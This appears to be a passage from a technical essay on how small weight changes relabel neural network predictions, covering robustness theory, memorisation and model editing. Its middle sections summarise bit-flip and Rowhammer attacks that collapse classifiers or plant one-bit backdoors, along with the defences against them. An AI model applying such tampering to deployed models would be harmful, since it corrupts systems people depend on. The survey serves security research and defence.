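The proof first considers one fixed function and random labels of 1 and −1. In the high-dimensional distributions the theorem covers, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so its chance of fitting all $N$ labels is at most about $e^{-Nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters effectively contains about $e^p$ functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $Nd/L^2$, which rearranges into the bound.

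The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise, that the parameters are not extremely large, and that the function depends smoothly on the parameters. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of them are nearly constant, or come from a mixture of distributions that satisfy it. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere qualify, but nobody has shown that photographs do. The main result concerns squared error, though a version covers other smooth losses. More recently, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extended the theory to classifiers, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) took up a case that Bubeck and Sellke had left open.

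They call their estimates for real data "highly speculative". For MNIST, they predict that a smooth fit needs 1 to 10 million parameters, while earlier experiments had reached high robust accuracy with 0.2 to 3 million. For ImageNet, they predict 10 to 100 billion, well above the 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time.

The law implies that smooth functions need many parameters, but it does not guarantee that training a large network will produce a smooth one, and it concerns changes to the input, not to the weights. A very large model can be very smooth in its input and still be extremely easy to relabel, as in the example Bubeck and Sellke use to show that their bound is nearly optimal. They place a smooth bump around each training example, with height equal to its label $y_i$, and add the bumps together. The examples lie far enough apart that each bump falls to zero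 before it reaches the next example, so changing the single parameter $y_i$ from 1 to −1 relabels one training example and no others. With 50,000 examples, moving $y_i$ to the boundary at zero changes the list of labels by only 0.4 per cent of its norm.

Even for changed pictures, greater width does not always help. *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) found that wider networks were more robust when training started from very small weights, outside the lazy regime. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reports that width improved robust accuracy in earlier adversarially trained networks, but it also found that wider networks did worse on robust regularisation, the part of training meant to keep predictions steady when a picture changes slightly.

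### Random damage, rounding and pruning

Weights also change for reasons unrelated to any particular picture. Memory faults flip stored bits, and engineers often compress a network before using it. Most such changes do little harm because, as with random directions, their effects on any one margin mostly cancel.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, reversed the signs of randomly chosen weights in 48 ImageNet networks. For many architectures, even 100,000 reversals did not consistently reduce accuracy. In a network with 25 million weights, that would be 0.4 per cent of the weights. Reversing a weight's sign changes it by twice its size, so the norm of the total change would be about 13 per cent of the norm of all the weights.

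Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values. If a layer's largest weight is five times as large as a typical one, rounding to 8 bits moves the weights by about 1 per cent of the layer's norm, and rounding to 4 bits by about 20 per cent. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists accuracies for networks at both precisions. On CIFAR-10, going from 8 bits to 4 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet from 92.2 to 91.9 per cent, and that of VGG, a wider network, from 93.2 to 92.6. On ImageNet, the ResNet fell from 69.5 to 66.8 per cent and the VGG from 73.3 to 71.8. The wider network lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10 but less on ImageNet, so these results show no clear trend with size.

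A loss of 2.7 points still means that many pictures change label. ImageNet's usual validation set has 50,000 pictures, so the 4-bit ResNet mislabels at least 1,360 that the 8-bit version labels correctly. These relabellings are accidental, since nobody chose the pictures or their new labels.

Pruning usually does little harm because small weights contribute little to a layer's norm. If the weights follow a bell curve, the smaller half account for only 7 per cent of the squared norm, so setting them to zero moves the layer by about 27 per cent of its norm. But pruning isn't always harmless, as Evans and Tanner showed with a backdoored ResNet-18.

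In rare cases, random bit flips can also ruin a model's predictions. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which each bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 (5.2 per cent) its predictions collapsed. For some of these trials, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse.

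Having more weights doesn't by itself protect a network from this risk, because at a fixed fault rate per bit, a network with ten times as many stored bits has ten times as many flips on average. Whether the risk grows with size depends on whether the number of critical bits also grows, not on the share of weights that are redundant.

### Why one bit can matter so much

Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 give the fraction, which sets the finer digits. The value is

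$$(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-127}\times\left(1+\frac{m}{2^{23}}\right),$$

where $s$, $e$ and $m$ are the numbers that these three groups of bits encode. The table shows what one flip does to a weight of 0.05. The last row assumes an 8-bit format with steps of 0.001.

| Bit that flips | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.050000004 | 0.000000004 |
| Sign bit | −0.05 | 0.1 |
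| Highest exponent bit | $1.7\times10^{37}$ | $1.7\times10^{37}$ |
| Highest bit, 8-bit format | −0.078 | 0.128 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies this weight by $2^{128}$. The result is far larger than the norm of all the other weights combined, so this one-bit change is a large weight perturbation in Euclidean distance. A sign flip is less extreme, but a pattern that raised a neuron's output through this weight now lowers it by the same amount. In a convolutional layer, the altered weight is also applied at every position in the image.

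One flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most about half the format's range, so it cannot produce an enormous value. Quantisation therefore limits the damage, but only for the numbers it covers. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, point out that quantised classifiers keep a few numbers, such as biases, at higher precision. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, one random flip among the 8-bit weights typically caused no loss of accuracy, while one among the high-precision numbers typically lowered accuracy by 75 points. The 8-bit weights made up between 90.3 and 99.8 per cent of the stored bits in the six image classifiers they tested, so flips spread evenly over a network usually seem harmless.

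### What a few chosen bits can do

In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin and colleagues introduced a method of flipping chosen bits in quantised networks. According to *BitFlipScope* (2025), 13 flips reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The network has roughly 90 million bits. *BitFlipScope* also describes later tests on 11 architectures, in which between 2 and 24 flips were enough to ruin a network.

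Flipping sign bits alone can have the same effect. Galil and colleagues removed 99.8 per cent of a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy with two sign flips. Ten flips removed more than 60 per cent of the original accuracy in 43 of their 48 networks. They compared different sizes within five families of networks, including ResNets and vision transformers, and found no clear relation between size and vulnerability. In a network that both outlines and names objects, one flip changed a dog's label but left its outline almost intact.

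In most of these results nearly every prediction fails, which is the opposite of selective relabelling. Bai and colleagues studied the selective case by taking 1,000 pictures one at a time and making the network give each a chosen wrong label. They succeeded every time. The average number of flips was as follows:

| 8-bit network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| ResNet, twice as wide | 8.8 | 8.5 |
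| VGG | – | 69.9 |

Wider networks needed more flips, and Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that width gives some protection. But doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in most layers, and the flips needed as a share of all the weights fell by about 60 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70 per cent on ImageNet. By that measure, the wider networks were much easier to relabel. Width also can't fully explain the VGG result, since doubling the ResNet's width on ImageNet increased the number of flips by only 15 per cent.

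These edits change few weights, but the changes need not be small. Moving seven weights by 0.5 each gives a change of norm 1.3, nearly four times the smallest relabelling change in the earlier final-layer example.

Their side effects were also larger than the averages suggest. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet's accuracy on the remaining pictures fell only from 69.50 to 69.41 per cent, but that is about 45 fewer correct answers among 50,000 pictures. If most of those errors fall in the relabelled picture's class, which has 50 pictures, the network could lose nearly all its correct answers in that class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 4 points.

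Changing a single bit of a network's weights can be enough to relabel a picture if the picture is changed too. In 2025 *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* reported a one-bit change that made classifiers give a chosen label to pictures containing a trigger. It worked on 99.6 per cent of such pictures on average and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.06 per cent. Li's conference slides on the work list ResNet-18, VGG-16, PreActResNet-18 and a vision transformer among the networks. Those networks stored their weights at full precision. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results for quantised networks, with 98.9 per cent success and no average loss of accuracy. Neither result shows that changing one bit can relabel an unaltered picture.

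An attack that succeeds in software may fail on a physical device. Rowhammer is a hardware weakness in which heavy use of one row of a memory chip disturbs bits in nearby rows. *ROBBIN* (2026) notes that it can flip additional bits, which may overwhelm the intended effect, and that vulnerable bits differ greatly between chips. Still, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on a graphics card, where a single flip reduced a network's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent.

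### Protecting stored weights

Operators can check whether the weights have changed by computing a checksum, a short code derived from all the stored bits, and comparing it with one recorded when the network was known to be sound. A good checksum detects a change to a single bit, but it can't repair the weights, and a change can do harm before the next check. Operators can also run a second network and compare the two networks' outputs. In tests by Abumandour and colleagues, a defence of this kind flagged more than 96 per cent of inputs after the weights had changed, but it could not restore the correct answers. Their attack made the whole network fail, and a comparison of outputs would have far less to detect if only one picture changed label.

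Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so the hardware can detect and repair some faults. Lin and colleagues recommended it for the graphics card they tested, where it can slow neural networks by up to 10 per cent. But in August 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto defeated it on four models of Nvidia workstation card, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. It also cannot stop someone who can write to the weights normally, because the memory computes new check bits for each value written. A separately stored checksum would reveal that edit.

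Designers can also limit the values weights can take. Piecewise clustering, for example, trains a network to avoid weights close to zero. In tests by Bai and colleagues, it raised the average number of flips needed to relabel one picture from 5.6 to 18.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to 51.1 on ImageNet. Every attempt still succeeded, and the method lowered the network's accuracy by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points on ImageNet.

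Binarisation allows each weight only two values. *RA-BNN* (2021) calls it the most effective defence against bit flips that ruin a network. It helps less against flips that redirect predictions to a chosen class. *T-BFA* (2020) found that these attacks needed about five times as many flips in a binarised network and about twice as many with clustering, but still succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time. In tests by Abumandour and colleagues, limiting the range of activations made no difference, because 8-bit networks already clip activations to nearly the same range.

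## What relabelling shows about how a network stores categories

If a small weight change can make a network label one picture of a cat "dog" without changing its labels for other cats, perhaps the network never stored a general category for cats. On this patchwork reading of relabelling, the category might be a collection of local assignments, each covering a few similar pictures, that an editor can change one at a time. Human concepts don't seem to work like this. Someone persuaded that the animal in one photograph is a dog will also call it a dog in the next.

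If we treat the edited network as a different network, relabelling shows much less, because the short distance between the two in weight space reveals little about how the original distinguishes cats from dogs.

### Networks can store arbitrary labels

Networks can learn categories whose images share nothing but a label, which supports the patchwork reading. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained standard networks on the CIFAR-10 training images with randomly assigned labels. The table compares the results with training on the true labels.

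| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Dense network, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. They did no better than guessing on new pictures, because the random labels had no pattern to learn. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

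Storing these labels takes little of a network's capacity. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, so the labels of 50,000 pictures carry about 166,000 bits. The small Inception network has 1.65 million weights, about ten for each of those bits.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ parameters can give any labels to $n$ pictures with $d$ pixel values each. One such network computes

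$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0).$$

The $d$ weights in $a$ order the pictures along a line, and each threshold $b_j$ lies just before the $j$th picture, so neuron $j$ outputs zero for all earlier pictures. Choosing $v_1$ sets the first picture's label, choosing $v_2$ then sets the second's, and so on. This works for any list of labels, including one that differs from the current list by a single label.

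This shows that a network can store a patchwork, but not that it does so when the labels follow a pattern. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. The networks had learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly concludes that a learning method can generalise well without being limited to simple models. Even networks trained on random labels store more than a list. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), they still learn properties of the pictures, which can help when they later learn other labels.

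### Memorised exceptions and ordinary pictures

Networks also memorise some pictures when the labels are real. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much a network memorises a training picture by the difference

$$P(\text{correct label}\mid\text{picture included})-P(\text{correct label}\mid\text{picture left out}).$$

Both probabilities are for the same picture, over repeated training runs. A score near 1 means that networks label the picture correctly only if they have trained on it, while a score near 0 means that the other training pictures are enough to learn its label.

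Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70 per cent of the pictures, because leaving out one picture at a time would have required millions of training runs. They then compared the networks that had seen a given picture with those that had not. About 32 per cent of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, and many of the highest-scoring pictures were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the 32 per cent lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random pictures. Memorised pictures therefore help the network label new ones, which a list of unconnected pictures and labels would not do.

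In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested how easily a network loses a memorised label. They gave a tenth of CIFAR-10's training pictures a wrong label and trained a ResNet-9, a small residual network, on the whole set. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, they switched off channels one by one until the prediction changed. A channel is the output of one convolutional filter across the whole picture. At each step, they looked for the channel that mattered most for the chosen picture compared with a random batch of others. To avoid exploiting adversarial weaknesses, they averaged the predictions over five noisy copies of the picture.

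Changing the prediction required switching off an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Afterwards, accuracy on the remaining training pictures was on average 10 per cent higher in the mislabelled cases than in the correctly labelled ones. The patchwork reading therefore fits memorised exceptions better than ordinary pictures, whose labels depend on channels also used to classify many other pictures. But switching off a channel can be a large weight change, so these counts don't give the size of the smallest edit that would relabel a picture.

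Maini and colleagues also trained a network in which some channels were active for every picture and others only for particular pictures. Switching off the picture-specific channels cut accuracy on CIFAR-10's mislabelled pictures from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training pictures fell only from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent, and test accuracy rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. A network can therefore have a general part and a removable part that stores exceptions, but this one did so because its training method imposed that division.

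### Class regions around a picture

Some evidence for the patchwork reading comes from changing pictures instead of weights. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) searched for a single change that could be added to many different pictures to give each one its own chosen label. With a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 224×224-pixel pictures, this worked for about 160 pictures at once.

Fort uses such results to estimate how many regions of different classes surround a picture. If there are $C$ classes, a random image change gives all $n$ pictures their chosen labels with probability $1/C^n$. In his model, each picture must therefore have about $C^n$ regions around it for one suitable change to exist. With 100 pictures and 1,000 classes, that is $10^{300}$. Fort writes the estimate as $10^{\mathcal{O}(100)}$, meaning that the exponent is on the order of a hundred.

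This estimate doesn't follow from the attacks alone. Suppose there are two classes and one flat boundary near each picture, so each picture has only two regions around it. If the boundaries face in independent directions, the same change applied to all $n$ pictures can still put each one on whichever side the attacker chooses. That allows $2^n$ combinations of labels, so the formula would give $2^n$ regions around each picture instead of two.

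More direct evidence comes from experiments on single pictures. Fort found a change to a picture of an aeroplane that produced one chosen label when added once, another when added twice, and so on for five labels. He also found a flat slice through the space of pictures on which the regions of different classes spelled out letters. These experiments show that many class regions can lie around one picture, but they don't confirm the enormous estimate.

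The settings also differed from those of ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were larger than the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value, even at high resolution. Most of the pictures came from CIFAR-10, while the network was trained on ImageNet, and random noise worked as well as real pictures.

Fort also compared a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10's true labels with one trained on random labels. The network trained on random labels was easier to attack and allowed attacks on more pictures at once. This counts against the simplest patchwork reading, because learning real categories made a network less vulnerable than memorising random labels did.

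These results all concern altered pictures, so the number of regions around a picture doesn't show how many weight changes would relabel it.

In the forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Davis writes that adversarial examples, which are made by changing the picture, suggest that a network trained to recognise birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that leaves out many obvious birds. Davis also discusses an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, which shows that a network can classify almost every input correctly even when its category boundary has the wrong shape. The network had to separate points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so misclassified points still existed on both spheres.

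The essay also gives a reason not to contrast networks too sharply with human concepts. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist altered pictures, then looked for image changes that still fooled them. Those with a Euclidean norm of up to 30 also altered what people reported seeing, while random changes of that size did not. For comparison, two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. Participants saw each picture for at most 0.8 seconds, but the result suggests that human categories also have boundaries surprisingly close to ordinary pictures.

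### Why an edit may reveal little about the original network

The best argument for the different-network reading is that some edits work whatever the original network has learned. Even if a network had no defect in its categories and labelled every picture exactly as a careful person would, someone could still relabel one input by adding a neuron that responds only to that input.

This edit may be large, whereas on the patchwork reading a small one should be enough. But a small edit wouldn't be decisive either, because any trainable network has to respond to small weight changes. The size of the edit required and which other pictures change label with it are more informative.

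#### Features that gather by class

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) gives direct evidence that trained networks organise pictures by class. The researchers kept training networks that already labelled almost all their training pictures correctly, and observed a process they call neural collapse. In three types of network and seven datasets, the final-layer features of each class gathered around their mean. The class means moved towards equal distances from their overall average and equal angles to one another. Each class's row of final-layer weights lined up with that class's mean, so the network increasingly chose the class with the nearest mean.

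Complete collapse would make it impossible to relabel just one training picture by editing the final layer. Every training cat would have the same feature vector, so the edit would relabel either all of them as dogs or none of them.

The size of the edit follows from the geometry. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the class means average zero. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two means is then $-1/(C-1)$. If each mean has norm $m$ and each row of weights has norm $w$, every training picture has the margin

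$$\gamma=wm\,\frac{C}{C-1}.$$

The smallest final-layer change that closes the gap $\gamma$ has norm $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}\,m)$. This is about 25 per cent of the layer's norm with ten classes and 2.2 per cent with 1,000. All the wrong classes are equally easy to reach, and pictures outside the edited class keep their labels.

Real features never collapse completely, so selective edits are still possible. Suppose a cat's features differ from the class mean by 5 per cent of their norm. An edit that leaves the logits at the class mean unchanged can use only that difference, so it must be at least 20 times as large as the unrestricted edit. An edit that only has to preserve the other cats' labels, rather than those logits, could be smaller.

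However, neural collapse doesn't show that a network has a meaningful concept. None of its properties requires the labels to make sense, and a class can include memorised exceptions. Feldman and Zhang took fixed features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. This gave 38 training pictures with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised pictures close to others with the same label, so the final layer could label them correctly without training on them.

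Collapse is also less evident on new pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports no collapse on the test set for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training pictures went with worse test performance. The tight clusters are therefore partly a result of training on those particular pictures, and an argument based on them may not apply to a photograph the network has never seen.

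#### Gradients that cluster

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, compared each logit's weight gradients across pictures. The gradients of the "dog" logit, for example, pointed in similar directions for all pictures, and slightly more so for pictures of dogs. The gradients of different logits were almost perpendicular. A small weight change that raises the "dog" logit for one picture therefore tends to raise it for many others.

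In their simplified model, each gradient is the sum of a part common to all pictures and a random part specific to one picture. Let $q$ be the typical cosine between two pictures' gradients for the same logit. The smallest weight change that raises the logit by 1 for one picture then raises it by about $q$ for the others. An edit that uses only the picture-specific part hardly affects the others, but its norm is $1/\sqrt{1-q}$ times as large. That factor is 1.4 when $q$ is 0.5 and 3.2 when $q$ is 0.9.

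Fort and Ganguli found that gradients cluster by logit even before training, so this clustering isn't evidence of a learned category. In the final layer, it arises partly because each logit has its own row of weights. Clustering by class would be more informative. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) reports that gradients cluster by logit before training and by class afterwards, which would mean that training had organised the network's sensitivity around its categories.

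Learning an exception may also work against learning the rest of the class. Maini and colleagues found that the average gradients of correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.75 for most of the time the network was memorising the wrong labels. Part of this opposition is unavoidable, because the total gradient approaches zero as training settles, so the contributions of the two groups have to cancel regardless of what the network has learned.

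#### Where an edit works and where information is stored

Research on language models gives another reason for caution. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing works best in the layers where a fact appears to be stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly, such as which country a city is in.

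Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in a model. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, so that the model usually loses the correct answer. It then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those activations carry the fact. Separately, they made a rank-one edit to one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer.

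The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In the paper's words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The relation is weak partly because the edits nearly always worked. Average success was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little in further tests with four editing methods and several kinds of edit. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variation in those tests, and tracing added at most 3.2 points.

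The relation between where tracing finds a fact and where editing works may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of always writing from left to right. Across the layers of LLaDA, tracing results and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing still worked well in layers where tracing found less of the fact.

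These figures don't apply directly to image classifiers, because a fact links a subject to an answer across many possible sentences, whereas relabelling may concern only one picture. In both cases, though, a successful edit to one layer doesn't prove that the layer held the original information. In Evans and Tanner's small network, for example, retraining any one of the five layers could flip the same label.

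Maini and colleagues tested a larger image classifier, a ResNet-9. They reset one layer to its initial random weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled pictures, keeping the other layers fixed. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their memorised wrong labels, although the retraining had not included those pictures. This means that none of these layers was necessary on its own for storing the wrong labels. Editing one of them could still change a label, but that would not show where the network had stored the label.

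### Shared features that people don't use

Two explanations of adversarial examples lie between the patchwork and different-network readings. In both, a category depends on features shared by many pictures, but these features make the network fragile in ways people don't expect.

#### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed the first explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Some patterns in images help predict the label, even though a tiny change to the image can reverse them. A faint texture might be more common in photographs of dogs than of cats. Because training rewards only correct labels, a network can learn to use that texture. An adversarial change can then add it to a picture of a cat without visibly altering the cat's shape.

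Their main evidence came from training a new network on adversarial examples, using the wrong labels that an existing network had given them. To a person, every label in this training set looked wrong. The new network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, which suggests that the adversarial changes contained patterns that do help distinguish the classes.

Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) showed that this effect doesn't require altered pictures. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs (passes through the training set), after which it labelled 63.1 per cent of the test pictures correctly. He then collected the 18,768 training pictures it still got wrong and gave each one the wrong label the network had chosen. A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures labelled 49.7 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

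Wrong labels of this kind are very different from random ones, which left the networks of Zhang and colleagues at about 10 per cent test accuracy. A trained network's mistakes follow patterns that it also uses for its correct answers. If a network labels a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a second network trained on that mistake can learn the association and use it to recognise real frogs.

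Wallace interprets both experiments as a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one from its answers, which would mean that the new network's success needs no special explanation based on adversarial changes. Ilyas and colleagues replied that such imitation works only if the old network's mistakes contain useful features, as they had claimed. They also pointed to an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, who had constructed mislabelled adversarial examples whose labels matched a trained network's answers. A new network trained on these examples didn't learn the old one's boundary. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to use shared, predictive features, while others may exploit peculiarities of one network.

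If non-robust features also explain relabelling, an edit that changes how the network uses one feature should affect every picture containing it. A cat on a green lawn might change label along with a horse on a green field, while a photograph of the same cat indoors keeps its label. The network would then be assigning labels by the features pictures share, rather than separately for each picture or by the objects people see.

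#### Superposition

The second explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving features almost perpendicular directions, so that each feature interferes slightly with the others. The interference is usually harmless because only a few features are active at once and their effects partly cancel.

An adversarial change can make the interference add up. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions, so that two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. If an image change shifts each of 2,000 other features by 0.02 in whichever direction favours "dog", their combined effect on the dog feature is about

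$$2000\times0.02\times0.044\approx1.8.$$

If the signs were random, the effect would typically be only 0.04. This is the first view's argument about many small changes, applied to features instead of pixels or weights.

The individual features could be recognisable ones, such as ears or fur, and the weakness would come from packing too many of them into one space. Under superposition, relabelling one picture should also affect pictures with no obvious resemblance to it. An edit aligned with the first picture's feature vector overlaps slightly with many other features, so it would slightly affect pictures that contain those features. The effect depends on how many features are active and how their directions are arranged, so the example above illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much it contributes in real classifiers.

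### A test that could separate the readings

A direct test would relabel one picture and measure which others also change label. It would use several photographs of one cat, taken from different angles and in different places. After finding a small weight change that makes the network label one of these photographs "dog", the experimenter would count how many other pictures change from "cat" to "dog" in three groups: the other photographs of that cat, similar pictures of different cats, and the rest of the class. Similarity as people judge it may differ from similarity as computed from the network, so the test would need similar pictures chosen by each measure.

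The readings and explanations make different predictions.

| If this is correct | Other views of the object | Near neighbours | Rest of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork reading | Mostly keep their labels | Only near-duplicates change | Keeps its labels |
| A concept of this particular cat | Mostly change | Mostly keep their labels | Keeps its labels |
| Non-robust features | Change if they share the feature | Change if they share the feature | Changes where the feature occurs |
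| Different-network reading | Depends on the edit | Depends on the edit | Depends on the edit |

To test the different-network reading, the experimenter would have to repeat the test in several layers and with several measures of edit size. If one edit relabelled only the target and an equally small one relabelled the whole class, the result would depend more on the choice of edit than on how the network stores cats. That explanation would be less plausible if the same pictures changed label with the target under every method.

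The size of a selective edit would provide further evidence. Suppose the gradients of the target and another view have a cosine $c$. To first order, keeping the other view's logit gap fixed multiplies the norm of the required change by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

For a cosine of 0.3 this is 1.05, so separating the two views takes almost no extra weight change. For 0.9 it is 2.3, and for 0.99 it is 7.1. A patchwork should have many pairs of views that take little extra change to separate, whereas a network that treats the views as one object should need a large change to separate them.

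The test also needs a network known to store arbitrary assignments, such as the same architecture trained on random labels. If relabelling took equally large weight changes and had the same side effects in that network as in one trained on true labels, the patchwork reading would gain strong support. Comparing memorised and ordinary pictures within one network would also help, since the results of Maini and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of picture differ in how much their labels depend on the rest of the network.

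The scores that Hase and colleagues used for language models could be adapted to image classifiers. They measured whether an edited fact changed in the original sentence, whether the change carried over to paraphrases, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same. For an image classifier, other views of the same cat would replace the paraphrases, and different cats would replace the similar subjects. Work on editing vision transformers already measures how corrections spread within a category, but a category is much broader than the views of a single object.

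Feldman and Zhang ran a related test, leaving out training pictures instead of editing weights. They looked for test pictures that a network was at least 15 percentage points more likely to label correctly when its training set included a particular memorised picture of the same class. On ImageNet they found 1,462 such test pictures, or 2.9 per cent of the test set. For 1,298 of these, only one memorised training picture had an effect this large.

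When Feldman and Zhang removed all the influential training pictures from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 888 test pictures that those training pictures influenced fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent. Overall test accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, and the 888 pictures accounted for 2.4 of those points, so accuracy on the other test pictures hardly changed.

In most pairs the two pictures looked very similar. The strongest effects were nearly always between near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are the closest these results come to other views of one object. A memorised label therefore carries over to such views, which would not happen in a patchwork with a separate entry for every picture. It reaches only a few pictures, though, which fits a patchwork of small groups.

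Retraining without a picture can change all the weights, so the result may not hold for a small edit to a finished network. The result also changed when Feldman and Zhang retrained only the final layer. They still found 457 pairs in which one picture strongly influenced the other, but the pictures in most pairs did not look alike.
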